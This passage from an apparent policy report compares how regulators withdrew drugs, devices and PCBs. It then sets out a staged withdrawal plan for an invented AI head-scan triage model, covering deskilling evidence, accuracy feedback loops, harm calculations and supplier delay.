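| Claude, US health department | Barred in February 2026 | A few hours to save work | Disputed | None | Lost chats and code; no reported harm to patients | Weak |
| Rofecoxib | Barred at once in 2004 | Same | Yes | None | Ended exposure to a doubled risk of heart attack | Strong on the drug, weak on the withdrawal |
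| Makena | Barred at once in 2023 | Same | None proven | Leftover stock only | Repeat premature births 26.7% before, 26.4% after | Moderate |

### Grandfathering

Grandfathering, or letting people keep using the old technology, made sense for patients with HVAD heart pumps, because removing a pump was dangerous and keeping it endangered nobody else. But it prolonged harm from PCB transformers and old coal plants, whose owners could save money by putting other people at risk.

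Deadlines for phasing out PCBs worked in Toronto and Czechia, which also had records of where the PCBs were and somewhere to destroy the waste. Deadlines seem to have achieved much less in countries that lacked these.

A deadline suits equipment that its owner can replace safely. It would have been cruel for HVAD patients, who would benefit more from a guaranteed minimum period of support.

A closed list of existing users is useful in either situation, and co-proxamol's exception suffered from not having one.

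### Restricted access

The case for natalizumab's return rests partly on evidence that multiple sclerosis can become active again when patients stop taking the drug. *Natalizumab in Multiple Sclerosis*, a review, describes an analysis of 1,866 trial patients who had stopped. Among the 544 who took no other drug afterwards, disease activity returned and peaked after four to seven months. In a smaller randomised trial of a 24-week break, it returned in 7 of 41 patients.

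Even patients who had long been stable on natalizumab could relapse after stopping it. Another trial took patients off the drug after at least five years with no clinical signs of disease. The researchers stopped recruiting for ethical reasons after many of the first 15 patients had severe relapses, according to *Quantification of γδ T cells and HLA-DR+ NK cells*. A permanent ban in 2005 would therefore have caused considerable harm from withdrawal to prevent a brain infection that then affected about 1 in 1,000 patients.

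Restricted access had a further advantage for natalizumab because the risk turned out to vary enormously between users, and doctors could eventually identify the patients in most danger. Alosetron's programme could not identify the patients at highest risk, but it reserved the drug for the women with most to gain.

The same mechanism harmed patients when it interrupted a treatment they could not safely miss, as with clozapine. It did less harm with rosiglitazone because most patients had other options.

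Restrictions may work only while someone enforces them. In the Spanish region of Valencia, officials tried to reduce prescribing of fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid, for pain not caused by cancer. *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* reports that extra steps for prescribers steadily reduced these prescriptions, which gradually rose again after the steps were removed. Reported harm from alosetron did not rebound in this way when its restrictions were gradually loosened, perhaps because doctors had few reasons to prescribe it widely by then.

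### Transition periods

A transition period helps if it gives people time to get a replacement ready for users. Manufacturers used the years before the CFC albuterol ban to build enough capacity to make the replacement inhalers. Primatene Mist users had three years' notice, but there was still no substitute at the end, so the notice only delayed the point at which they had to go without one.

Co-proxamol's phase-out was probably longer than most patients needed, since nearly all of the first year's fall in prescribing came within six months. A rough calculation suggests that about 180 more people died than would have after an abrupt withdrawal. Hawton and colleagues count 230 people in England and Wales who died by suicide or accident in 2004 after taking co-proxamol and no other drug. If these deaths had then fallen as fast as Irish overdoses did after the abrupt withdrawal there, to 28,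 16 and 6 percent of the earlier level in successive years, about 115 people would have died during the three-year phase-out. The actual number was 299.

That estimate favors the Irish approach, because fatal overdoses may not fall as fast as nonfatal ones and some people would have overdosed on another drug instead. It also leaves out pain. But it suggests that a six-month transition for most patients, and a longer one for a closed list of patients who could not switch, would have been better than three years for everyone.

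Prescribers also need time to learn how to use the substitute safely. After concerns about valproate, an epilepsy drug, doctors prescribed lamotrigine more often to pregnant women. Pregnancy speeds up the breakdown of lamotrigine, so doctors have to adjust the dose. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* attributes nine maternal deaths to doctors not adjusting it.

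### Allocation by need

There is very little evidence that giving scarce substitutes first to the people in most danger limits harm. The Veterans Health Administration ranked its patients this way after the Philips recall, but nobody compared their health with that of patients in Philips' own queue.

Ranking users by risk can also do harm if it delays deliveries. In the earlier example of 10,000 device users, giving the first replacements to the 1,000 people at highest risk reduced the year's serious harms from 13.75 to 10. If the ranking delayed every delivery, each month of delay would add about 0.8 harms because everyone would spend longer on the old device. A delay of about four and a half months would cancel the benefit.

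Ranking users by risk is therefore worthwhile if their risks differ widely and staff can quickly identify who is at higher risk. If medical records lack the necessary facts, such as whether a patient's breathing machine contains black particles, staff could start with a short questionnaire and hold a full appointment later.

### Advice to users

Regulators can issue advice quickly and easily, but its effects are hard to predict. British doctors kept prescribing co-proxamol for 20 years after a 1985 warning. *Impact of EMA regulatory label changes on systemic diclofenac initiation* found that a European warning about the anti-inflammatory drug diclofenac had different effects in Scotland, England, Denmark and the Netherlands. In Valencia, fentanyl prescribing began to rise after a national safety warning. The researchers attribute this to the warning having little effect, combined with a rebound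 from earlier restrictions.

With the Philips machines, people reacted too strongly, and Australian patients cut back on treatment despite advice to see a doctor first.

Advice has worked better when patients could tell whether it applied to them and act on it. Patients taking alosetron could notice constipation, for example, and those taking natalizumab could have a blood test. Advice to ask a doctor is much less useful when too many people need an appointment at once.

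### Look-back

A look-back comes after the harm and can repair only some kinds of it. It suited the kidney equation unusually well because patients had lost waiting time, which the transplant network could give back, and old blood tests could prove who had lost it. Nobody could do the same for Philips users, since no record shows how much foam each inhaled.

Relying on records also favours people who already had good access to care, so a look-back may need to accept weaker evidence from those who could not have had the test.

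### The case for immediate withdrawal

All these mechanisms take time, and regulators often start using them only after years of delay. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found a median of six years between the first report of a side effect and the first withdrawal in any country, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Doctors have become quicker to report side effects of new drugs, but this has not led to faster withdrawals.

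*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), an earlier paper by the same researchers, covered only drugs withdrawn because of deaths. Of those launched after 1950, 47 percent were not withdrawn in any country until more than two years after the first reported death. Withdrawal took an average of 13 years when people had died from overdoses, as with co-proxamol, compared with 4 years for deaths at normal doses. Regulators may find it easier to blame an overdose on the patient than on the drug.

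Some of this delay was unavoidable. A first report is often a single case, which may be a coincidence, and case reports were the main evidence for 79 of the 95 drugs withdrawn over deaths. Both reviews leave out drugs that caused early alarm but proved safe enough to keep. The list of 95 includes rosiglitazone, whose main alleged danger later looked doubtful. Onakpoya and colleagues recommend considering early suspension, which is easier to defend than permanent withdrawal because regulators can reverse it, as they did with natalizumab.

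Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, needed no transition period. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004 after a three-year trial found that long-term users had twice the heart attack risk of patients on a placebo. About 80 million people had taken it, but patients could switch to other painkillers. A transition period would mainly have served long-term users, who were in the most danger because the extra risk appeared in those who had taken the drug for more than 18 months.

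Merck could perhaps have limited treatment to less than 18 months instead of withdrawing the drug. But that would have relied on doctors to track how long each patient had taken it, and the drug had many competitors. The possible benefit was small compared with the harm if this approach failed.

Makena is a harder case because women had no proven alternative. In 2011 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for women carrying one baby who had previously given birth prematurely. Accelerated approval accepts early evidence that a drug is reasonably likely to help and requires a later trial to confirm the benefit. The first trial, of 463 women, had found fewer births before 37 weeks among those on Makena. The later trial, of 1,708 women, found no such reduction, with 23.1 percent of women on Makena and 21.9 percent on a placebo giving birth before 37 weeks. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*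 (Craven, 2023) reports that the babies of women on Makena did no better either.

In March 2023 the manufacturer, Covis, agreed to withdraw Makena but asked the FDA to let women finish their 21-week course (Axios, *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment*, 2023). Covis also wanted to use up its stock. The FDA refused both requests and ended the approval in April. According to BioPharma Dive, the agency found "an insufficient demonstration of effectiveness to balance any level of risk". Those risks include blood clots and allergic reactions (FDA, 2024).

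The refusal to allow a transition period was sound, because such a period protects patients from losing a benefit and the larger trial had found no benefit. Specialists in high-risk pregnancy agreed in the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine's *Response to the Food and Drug Administration's withdrawal of 17-alpha hydroxyprogesterone caproate*. They saw no evidence that finishing the course would help, and the FDA's drug centre had found no evidence that stopping early did harm. The FDA was also less strict in practice than it sounded, since it acknowledged that clinics and pharmacies still had stock and left its drug centre free to let current patients finish the course.

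*Poster Session 4* (Packer, Freret and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 16,000 births before the withdrawal with a similar number afterwards, all to women with an earlier premature birth. The share born before 37 weeks was 26.7 percent before the withdrawal and 26.4 percent after, and the share born before 34 weeks was 6.7 percent in both periods. This supports withdrawing the drug but does not specifically support refusing a wind-down, because the study excluded births from April to August 2023 to avoid women who might have stopped the drug in mid-pregnancy, and a wind-down would have covered those women.

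The more serious delay came earlier. The trial results came out in 2019, and the FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The company contested the proposal, so new patients could still start the drug for another two and a half years. Letting current patients finish treatment would have taken 21 weeks at most. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar, told Craven that the company's approach was "likely just an extension of sales".

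Immediate withdrawal is the right choice if a technology has no real benefit, or if users can safely switch to something about as good. The withdrawal of alosetron in 2000 was much harder on patients, because some had severe symptoms that nothing else controlled.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The table has 18 rows and at least six mechanisms, so there are only a few examples of each, and regulators did not choose among them at random. They tend to act gently when users depend heavily on a technology and abruptly when they don't. Makena's withdrawal looks harmless mainly because the drug did not work, so it is weak evidence about whether fast withdrawals are safe in general.

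Regulators also combined mechanisms. Canada's PCB deadlines might have achieved little without inspectors and disposal plants, and data from one city cannot separate their effects. Reporting bias also makes inventories and registers look somewhat more effective than they are. An authority that keeps a good inventory can prove that it succeeded, while a badly run withdrawal may leave no figures at all, as with the English order on AI note-taking tools.

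Other events can distort even the better studies. Merck withdrew rofecoxib four months before the co-proxamol announcement, and concern about similar drugs then reduced prescribing of one group of co-proxamol's substitutes. In Ireland, drug overdoses of all kinds were already falling by 6.7 percent a year when co-proxamol was withdrawn, according to Corcoran and colleagues. That decline is far too small to explain an 84 percent drop, but it could make a smaller effect hard to detect.

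How long researchers track overdoses after a withdrawal also affects how much harm they find. Irish overdoses involving similar painkillers were 22 percent above their earlier level in the first year after the withdrawal and about 54 percent above it in the second and third, so a researcher who stopped after a year would have missed more than half of the later increase.

Wider research on drug regulation has the same weaknesses. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* notes that researchers have evaluated relatively few regulatory actions, and that better-designed studies tend to find smaller or mixed effects. *A systematic review of regulatory and educational interventions* covers efforts to reduce the use of sleeping pills. Seven of its eight studies of regulation reported success, but only two of the eight checked for side effects or switching. Both found that patients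 had moved to other drugs that doctors are advised not to use for sleep.

Randomised trials can test the effects of stopping a treatment. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* describes a small trial in which pharmacists reviewed antipsychotic drugs for people with dementia in care homes. Prescribing fell, and 28 percent of residents died with the review, compared with 35 percent without it, but with only 177 people in the trial, the difference could be due to chance. Psychiatric symptoms got worse among residents who had the review. Regulators could collect similar evidence during a staged withdrawal by choosing at random which hospitals or regions switch first.

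## How a clinically embedded AI model could be withdrawn

Withdrawing a technology from hospitals in random order is easier with software than with drugs, because a supplier can often switch software off at one hospital at a time. In an invented example, 100 hospitals use an AI model to sort urgent head scans. The model checks each scan as it arrives and moves any with signs of bleeding in the brain to the top of the radiologist's list. A radiologist still reads every scan.

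After two years, one hospital notices that the model often misses bleeds in patients who have had brain surgery. Their scans drop to the bottom of the list, and some patients wait hours for treatment they needed immediately. The supplier cannot explain the fault, so nobody can be sure that it affects only these patients. The regulator decides to withdraw the model, but by then the hospitals have organised their work around it.

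### Whether doctors lose their skill

The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres then used the tool on some days but not others.

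The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suspect that doctors had come to rely on the tool's marks and concentrated less without them.

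Over the same period, the number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, thought the heavier workload might explain the fall in detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

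One of the study's results supports the critics. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4 percent before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. Lost skill does not easily explain this, but a change in patients or workload could have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

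A later Norwegian trial is closer to a real withdrawal, because the researchers took the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
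| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate without it was about the same as before. The trial could have missed a moderate loss of skill, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 percent. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

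Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may reflect a temporary effect, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, a hospital that tests its staff's unaided performance while the AI is still in use may get worse results than it would after withdrawing the AI.

Okumura (2026), in *Reply to Henry and East*, reports that a three-year Japanese study also found no loss of skill in colonoscopies without AI. But Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in that study found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of patients examined without AI and only 0.7 percent of those examined with it. They suggest that the tool draws attention to trivial growths. Okumura replies that the numbers were small, 31 cancers and 16, and that the two groups of patients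 may have differed. The dispute matters for withdrawal because patients would lose little if regulators withdrew a tool that raised the detection rate without making them much safer.

Hospitals therefore cannot assume that their doctors have either lost or kept a skill. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular periods of work with the AI off. They argue that doctors who hand one task to a machine may become better at others, and that handing tasks over becomes unsafe only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the machine fails.

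### Staff and software that depend on the model

Withdrawing a model can leave a hospital short of staff even if its doctors have kept their skills. A hospital that uses the head-scan model might have cut its night shift from two radiologists to one because the model puts urgent scans first. Without it, the remaining radiologist would have to get through the whole list quickly to find the urgent ones.

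*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes how the University of Wisconsin's health system retired a model that was tied to staffing in this way. The model predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital increased its normal staffing, and the prediction was no longer useful. The retirement was easy because the hospital had already added the extra staff. Hospitals facing a compulsory withdrawal would have to plan to add staff before retiring the model.

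Most published examples of hospitals dropping AI involve tools that few people relied on, so they offer little guidance on withdrawing one that a hospital uses for every head scan. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* describes a tool at Baptist Health South Florida that was meant to direct patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90 percent of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when more suitable care was available.

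Other software may depend on the model. The head-scan ranking might also trigger a call to the stroke team or feed a display of waiting times, and those functions could fail without anyone realising why. The *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) from HSCC, a US health industry council, says that health organisations often cannot see which AI components their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, have used. Liao and colleagues admit that their own oversight committee may not know about AI inside broader products.

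Software developers have a standard way to withdraw a function. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites research on web services in which Yasmin and colleagues recommend marking a function as due for removal, with a warning and information about alternatives, before removing it.

### When a good model appears to be failing

Before withdrawing a model for poor accuracy, a regulator has to check that its accuracy is poor. A model that helps prevent the events it predicts can appear less accurate as it helps prevent more of them.

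*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns when a patient with a severe infection is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the model assesses 1,000 patients and warns about 100. Without treatment, 60 of those 100 would develop low blood pressure, as would 20 of the other 900. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent 45 of the 60 cases.

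| | If nobody acted on the warnings | When doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings followed by low blood pressure | 60 of 100 (60%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Cases that the model had warned about | 60 of 80 (75%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| Patients without a warning who stayed well | 880 of 900 (98%) | 880 of 900 (98%) |

The model is equally good in both columns. An auditor who saw only the second column might recommend withdrawing it because 85 percent of its warnings were false. Without the model, the 45 cases it prevented would occur.

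In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) ran simulations with a published hospital model. The model's measured accuracy dropped as they made treatment more common and more effective, although its ability to predict had not changed. They warn that hospitals could abandon effective models in response to such a drop.

The most direct way to check whether the warnings help is to withhold them for some patients, chosen at random, and see what happens to those patients. That becomes hard to defend once the warnings are part of normal care, because those patients may get worse treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole hospitals or teams instead, though such trials are slow and expensive. A staged withdrawal also allows a similar comparison, between hospitals that still have the model and those that no longer do.

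Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction:

true share of correct warnings = observed share + (cases prevented per patient assessed ÷ share of patients with a warning)

In the example, doctors prevented 45 cases among 1,000 patients, or 4.5 percent, and 10 percent of patients had a warning. The corrected figure is 15% + (4.5% ÷ 10%) = 60%, which is the true value. Nobody can count prevented cases directly, so the researchers estimate them from how much more often patients are treated since the model arrived and how well the treatment works. If their estimate of how well the treatment works is wrong, the correction will be wrong too. Their method also covers only models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient.

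A simpler check is whether staff follow the warnings. If they mostly ignore them, apparent false alarms are probably false, but if they usually act on them, those alarms may have helped staff prevent the predicted harm. Some models do perform poorly. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and set off alerts in 18 percent of all hospital stays.

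A harmful model could also be left in use because its predictions look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a survival chance of under 10 percent for some transplant patients with lung failure. Doctors therefore don't offer them a machine that could keep them alive, the patients die, and the prediction looks correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* works out when this happens, and shows that a model can be doing harm even if it stays accurate after its introduction.

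The head-scan model is easier to judge because the bleed is on the scan whatever the doctor does next. But radiologists may read a scan less carefully if the model has ranked it low. They could then miss the same bleeds as the model, and the hospital would record both as right. To find such cases, independent radiologists would have to reread a random sample of scans without seeing the ranking.

### Where the comparison with drugs and devices fails

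When a drug loses its licence, patients and pharmacies usually still have some left. That leftover supply can be dangerous, as it was with co-proxamol, but it also gives people some time to adjust. A model that runs on its supplier's servers leaves no such supply and can become unavailable at all 100 hospitals in the same minute, so any transition period has to be planned.

Downloaded models have the reverse problem, because the supplier cannot switch them off. If the supplier has released a model's files, anyone may have copied them, and no sales record lists who did. A regulator can ban the use of these copies in patient care, but finding them would be harder than finding PCB transformers, which are large and cannot be duplicated for free.

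Many products may also be built on a single model. The head-scan tool could be one company's adaptation of a general image model that other companies use for chest X-rays and eye scans. If the general model has a fault, withdrawing only the head-scan tool would leave that fault in the other products. Withdrawing the general model would remove every product built on it, including some that work well. Drug regulators seldom face this choice, because withdrawing one painkiller does not stop the others from working.

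The substitute may also have the same fault. Surgeons could turn to the HeartMate 3 because its design was different from the HVAD's, but a rival head-scan model might use the same underlying model or have learned from similar scans. If few of those scans came from patients with earlier brain surgery, it could miss the same bleeds. Hospitals should test it on the scans that the first model got wrong. They can then run a *silent trial*, in which the model analyses new patients' scans but doctors do not see the results. *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* (Sendak, Vidal and colleagues, 2023) describes a children's hospital in Toronto that ran a silent trial before putting a model into practice.

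If switching off a model goes badly, the supplier can restore it within minutes, whereas a surgeon cannot restore a heart pump that quickly. It may also be possible to block the model for one group of patients and leave it running for the rest.

### A withdrawal plan for the head-scan model

The plan below takes about five months, with a little longer for hospitals that cannot be ready in time.

| When | What happens | Who has to act |
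|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | No new hospitals; patients with earlier brain surgery bypass the model | Regulator issues the order; supplier stops sales; hospitals redirect scans |
| Weeks 1 to 4 | Inventory of uses | Hospitals, supplier and makers of connected software |
| Week 2 until each hospital switches off | Second reader for scans ranked low | Hospitals, at the supplier's expense |
| Weeks 5 to 12 | Tests of staff without the ranking | Heads of radiology, who report to the regulator |
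| End of weeks 12, 15, 18 and 21 | 25 hospitals switch off each time | Regulator sets the order; supplier switches off; hospitals report delays |
| Up to 8 weeks longer | Exceptions | Regulator grants each one with an end date |
| Week 1 to the end of the year | Look-back at past scans | Hospitals search; supplier provides records; regulator checks |

**Inventory.** Each hospital lists where it uses the model, which other programs receive the ranking, and which jobs or shifts it has changed since the model arrived. The regulator needs these lists as well as the supplier's customer list, because the supplier does not know how hospitals have rearranged their staff. The regulator also asks hospitals about downloaded copies, which the supplier cannot see.

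**No new sites.** This costs existing patients nothing and stops the problem from growing, as with the HVAD.

**Restriction.** Scans from patients with earlier brain surgery go straight to a radiologist. This should not wait for the inventory, because those patients are in danger now. Hospital records may omit an operation done elsewhere, so the staff who take the scan also ask the patient or family and look for a scar.

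**Second reader.** Another radiologist quickly checks the scans that the model ranked low. If a hospital does 200 urgent head scans a week, of which 10 bypass the model and 25 go to the top of the list, the second reader has about 165 to check, or 24 a day. Small hospitals could share a reader who works remotely. This step catches missed bleeds and tests whether the fault affects anyone else. If it does, the regulator may have to abandon the staged plan.

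**Tests of unaided staff.** On some shifts the hospital hides the ranking, but the model keeps running in the background and raises an alarm if a suspected bleed has waited more than 15 minutes. The test measures how long bleeds wait for a radiologist. Serious harm would be too rare to measure usefully, occurring about once every five weeks in each hospital at the rates assumed below. A hospital that fails the test needs more radiologists or a tested substitute, and extra time helps only if the hospital is getting one of them.

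The regulator switches the model off site by site, in random order, among hospitals that have passed. If waiting times for bleeds rise at the first 25, it can restore the model there and fix the problem before switching it off at the next group. Any hospital that has passed should be free to stop using the model sooner.

Exceptions to the withdrawal would expire. A remote hospital with no radiologist at night might keep the restricted model for another eight weeks while it arranges cover. The exception would name the hospital, the reason and the end date, and the hospital would switch the model off on that date unless the regulator decided otherwise. Co-proxamol's exception had no end date and has lasted almost 19 years.

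In a look-back, software can compare the model's old rankings with radiologists' final reports to find bleeds that waited too long. Someone then has to reread at least a sample of the scans that both the model and the radiologist considered clear. Hospitals can notify the affected patients, offer treatment and pay compensation, but they cannot restore lost brain function the way the transplant network restored waiting time.

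The look-back depends on saving the evidence before anyone deletes it. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes that organisations start a withdrawal by preserving the system's outputs, decision logs and data. The supplier should also keep a sealed copy of the model so that investigators can rerun old scans through it.

Compensating people harmed by software can take much longer than switching it off. Frimpong describes how the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible childcare benefit fraud from 2013 to 2019. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and government reports in 2021 showed that it had compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims.

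### Immediate or staged switch-off

The choice between an immediate and a staged switch-off again comes down to comparing harms. Suppose the 100 hospitals together see 2,000 patients with bleeds each week, including 100 who have had brain surgery. The invented rates of serious harm from delay are:

| | Earlier brain surgery, per 1,000 bleeds | Everyone else, per 1,000 bleeds | Serious harms per week |
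|---|---|---|---|
| Model in full use | 60 | 10 | 25 |
| Model restricted | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| No model, hospitals unprepared | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| No model, hospitals prepared | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Hospitals need 12 weeks to prepare, whether or not the model is running. Over 24 weeks, the totals are:

| Policy | Serious harms |
|---|---|
| Leave the model in full use | 600 |
| Switch off everywhere at once | 840 |
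| Staged switch-off, no restriction | about 563 |
| Staged switch-off, restriction from week 2 | 485 |

Switching the model off everywhere at once is worse than doing nothing for 24 weeks, because it exposes 1,900 patients a week to longer delays to protect 100. Preparing first avoids most of that harm, and the restriction protects the 100 almost immediately.

An immediate switch-off could cause less harm than the staged plan if nobody can tell which patients the model fails, because hospitals then cannot restrict its use. The staged plan leaves the model running for an average of 16.5 weeks per hospital, while an immediate switch-off causes 12 weeks of disruption. In that case, an immediate switch-off is less harmful if the model in full use leads to more than about 42 serious harms a week. This threshold is below the 50 a week in unprepared hospitals because the staged withdrawal lasts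 longer than the disruption it avoids.

Immediate switch-off also beats an unrestricted staged plan if hospitals can recover quickly. If they needed only two weeks, the total would be 540. There is also no reason to wait if the model has no real benefit, or if an attacker may have tampered with it, because its past performance would then be no guide to its current behavior.

In practice, a regulator would not know these rates in week 1. The second reader would soon provide better estimates, so the regulator should treat the decision to stage the withdrawal as provisional from the start.

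### What proposals cover and the law leaves out

Regulators can already order a dangerous medical device off the market, but much of this plan goes beyond device law, which does not generally require hospitals to list every program that depends on a model, test their staff without it, or search old scans after a fault. Frimpong adds that the regulators of particular industries do not track when AI systems are retired.

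General guidance on AI covers withdrawal. In a voluntary framework, NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations to have procedures for phasing out AI safely. In its guidance on generative AI, NIST also tells them to consider dependencies between connected systems, according to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). Under the Australian government's *Decommission* standard, agencies should plan and document the shutdown of an AI system as a separate stage.

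Proposals for health care are more specific. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends a named steward for each model and a fixed sequence for handling problems, in which the model is paused, recalibrated and then retired. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that laboratories set thresholds in advance for issuing a warning or stopping a tool, and keep a plan for returning to the previous version. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* asks therapists to decide whether a patient's use of an AI tool will stop, continue or taper off when treatment ends, and how the patient will move to human support.

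Frimpong's 13-step protocol is the most detailed. Besides saving the records, an organisation would check whether staff can still do the work, give people a way to challenge past decisions, and name an officer responsible for any remaining harm. The paper illustrates the idea with past scandals but does not test the protocol in a real withdrawal.

These proposals mainly concern an organisation retiring its own tool. The head-scan model's 100 hospitals all depend on one supplier, and none of them can decide the order in which hospitals switch the model off or make the supplier pay for second readers. Only a regulator or a large joint buyer could do that. Frimpong also expects voluntary adoption to fail, because an organisation that documents its own mistakes creates evidence against itself, so those with the least to hide would be the ones to volunteer. Frimpong suggests making the protocol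 a condition of contracts or licences and protecting people who report problems in good faith. Hospitals could start with contracts, since they can negotiate those before any law changes.

### Whether staging lets suppliers delay

A supplier that earns money from every month of use has a reason to prefer a staged withdrawal and then to ask for more time. Makena's manufacturer kept its drug on sale for two and a half years after the FDA proposed withdrawing it. Hospitals may accept the delay. John Muir Health in California told Becker's Hospital Review that it had kept some disappointing AI projects because the suppliers seemed to be improving them. Waiting for improvements may be sensible for a harmless pilot, but a supplier can always promise that the next version will be better.

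In this invented example, each week that all 100 hospitals keep using the model without the restriction leads to 5 extra serious harms, while switching it off everywhere at once leads to 360. A staged withdrawal would lose its advantage if hospitals kept the unrestricted model for an average of 72 weeks, which is much shorter than the delay Makena's manufacturer gained.

The calculation shows no extra harm from a delay once the restriction is in place, but only because it assumes the model has no other faults. Nobody knows whether that is true, which is why the regulator wanted the model withdrawn.

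The regulator can answer the objection by making delay unprofitable and extensions hard to get. In week 1, it imposes the restriction and publishes every switch-off date. The supplier cannot sign up new hospitals, and it pays for the second readers until the last hospital switches the model off, so a longer withdrawal costs it more. Only a hospital can ask for an extension, and it has to show how it will use the time. A promised new version does not change any dates, and it has to pass the same tests as a rival product.

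Suppliers could still go to court, as Anthropic did over its removal from government systems, and a judge might suspend the switch-off dates. A regulator can limit the damage by issuing a separate order to keep patients with earlier brain surgery out of the model's queue, so that a challenge to the dates does not automatically lift that restriction.
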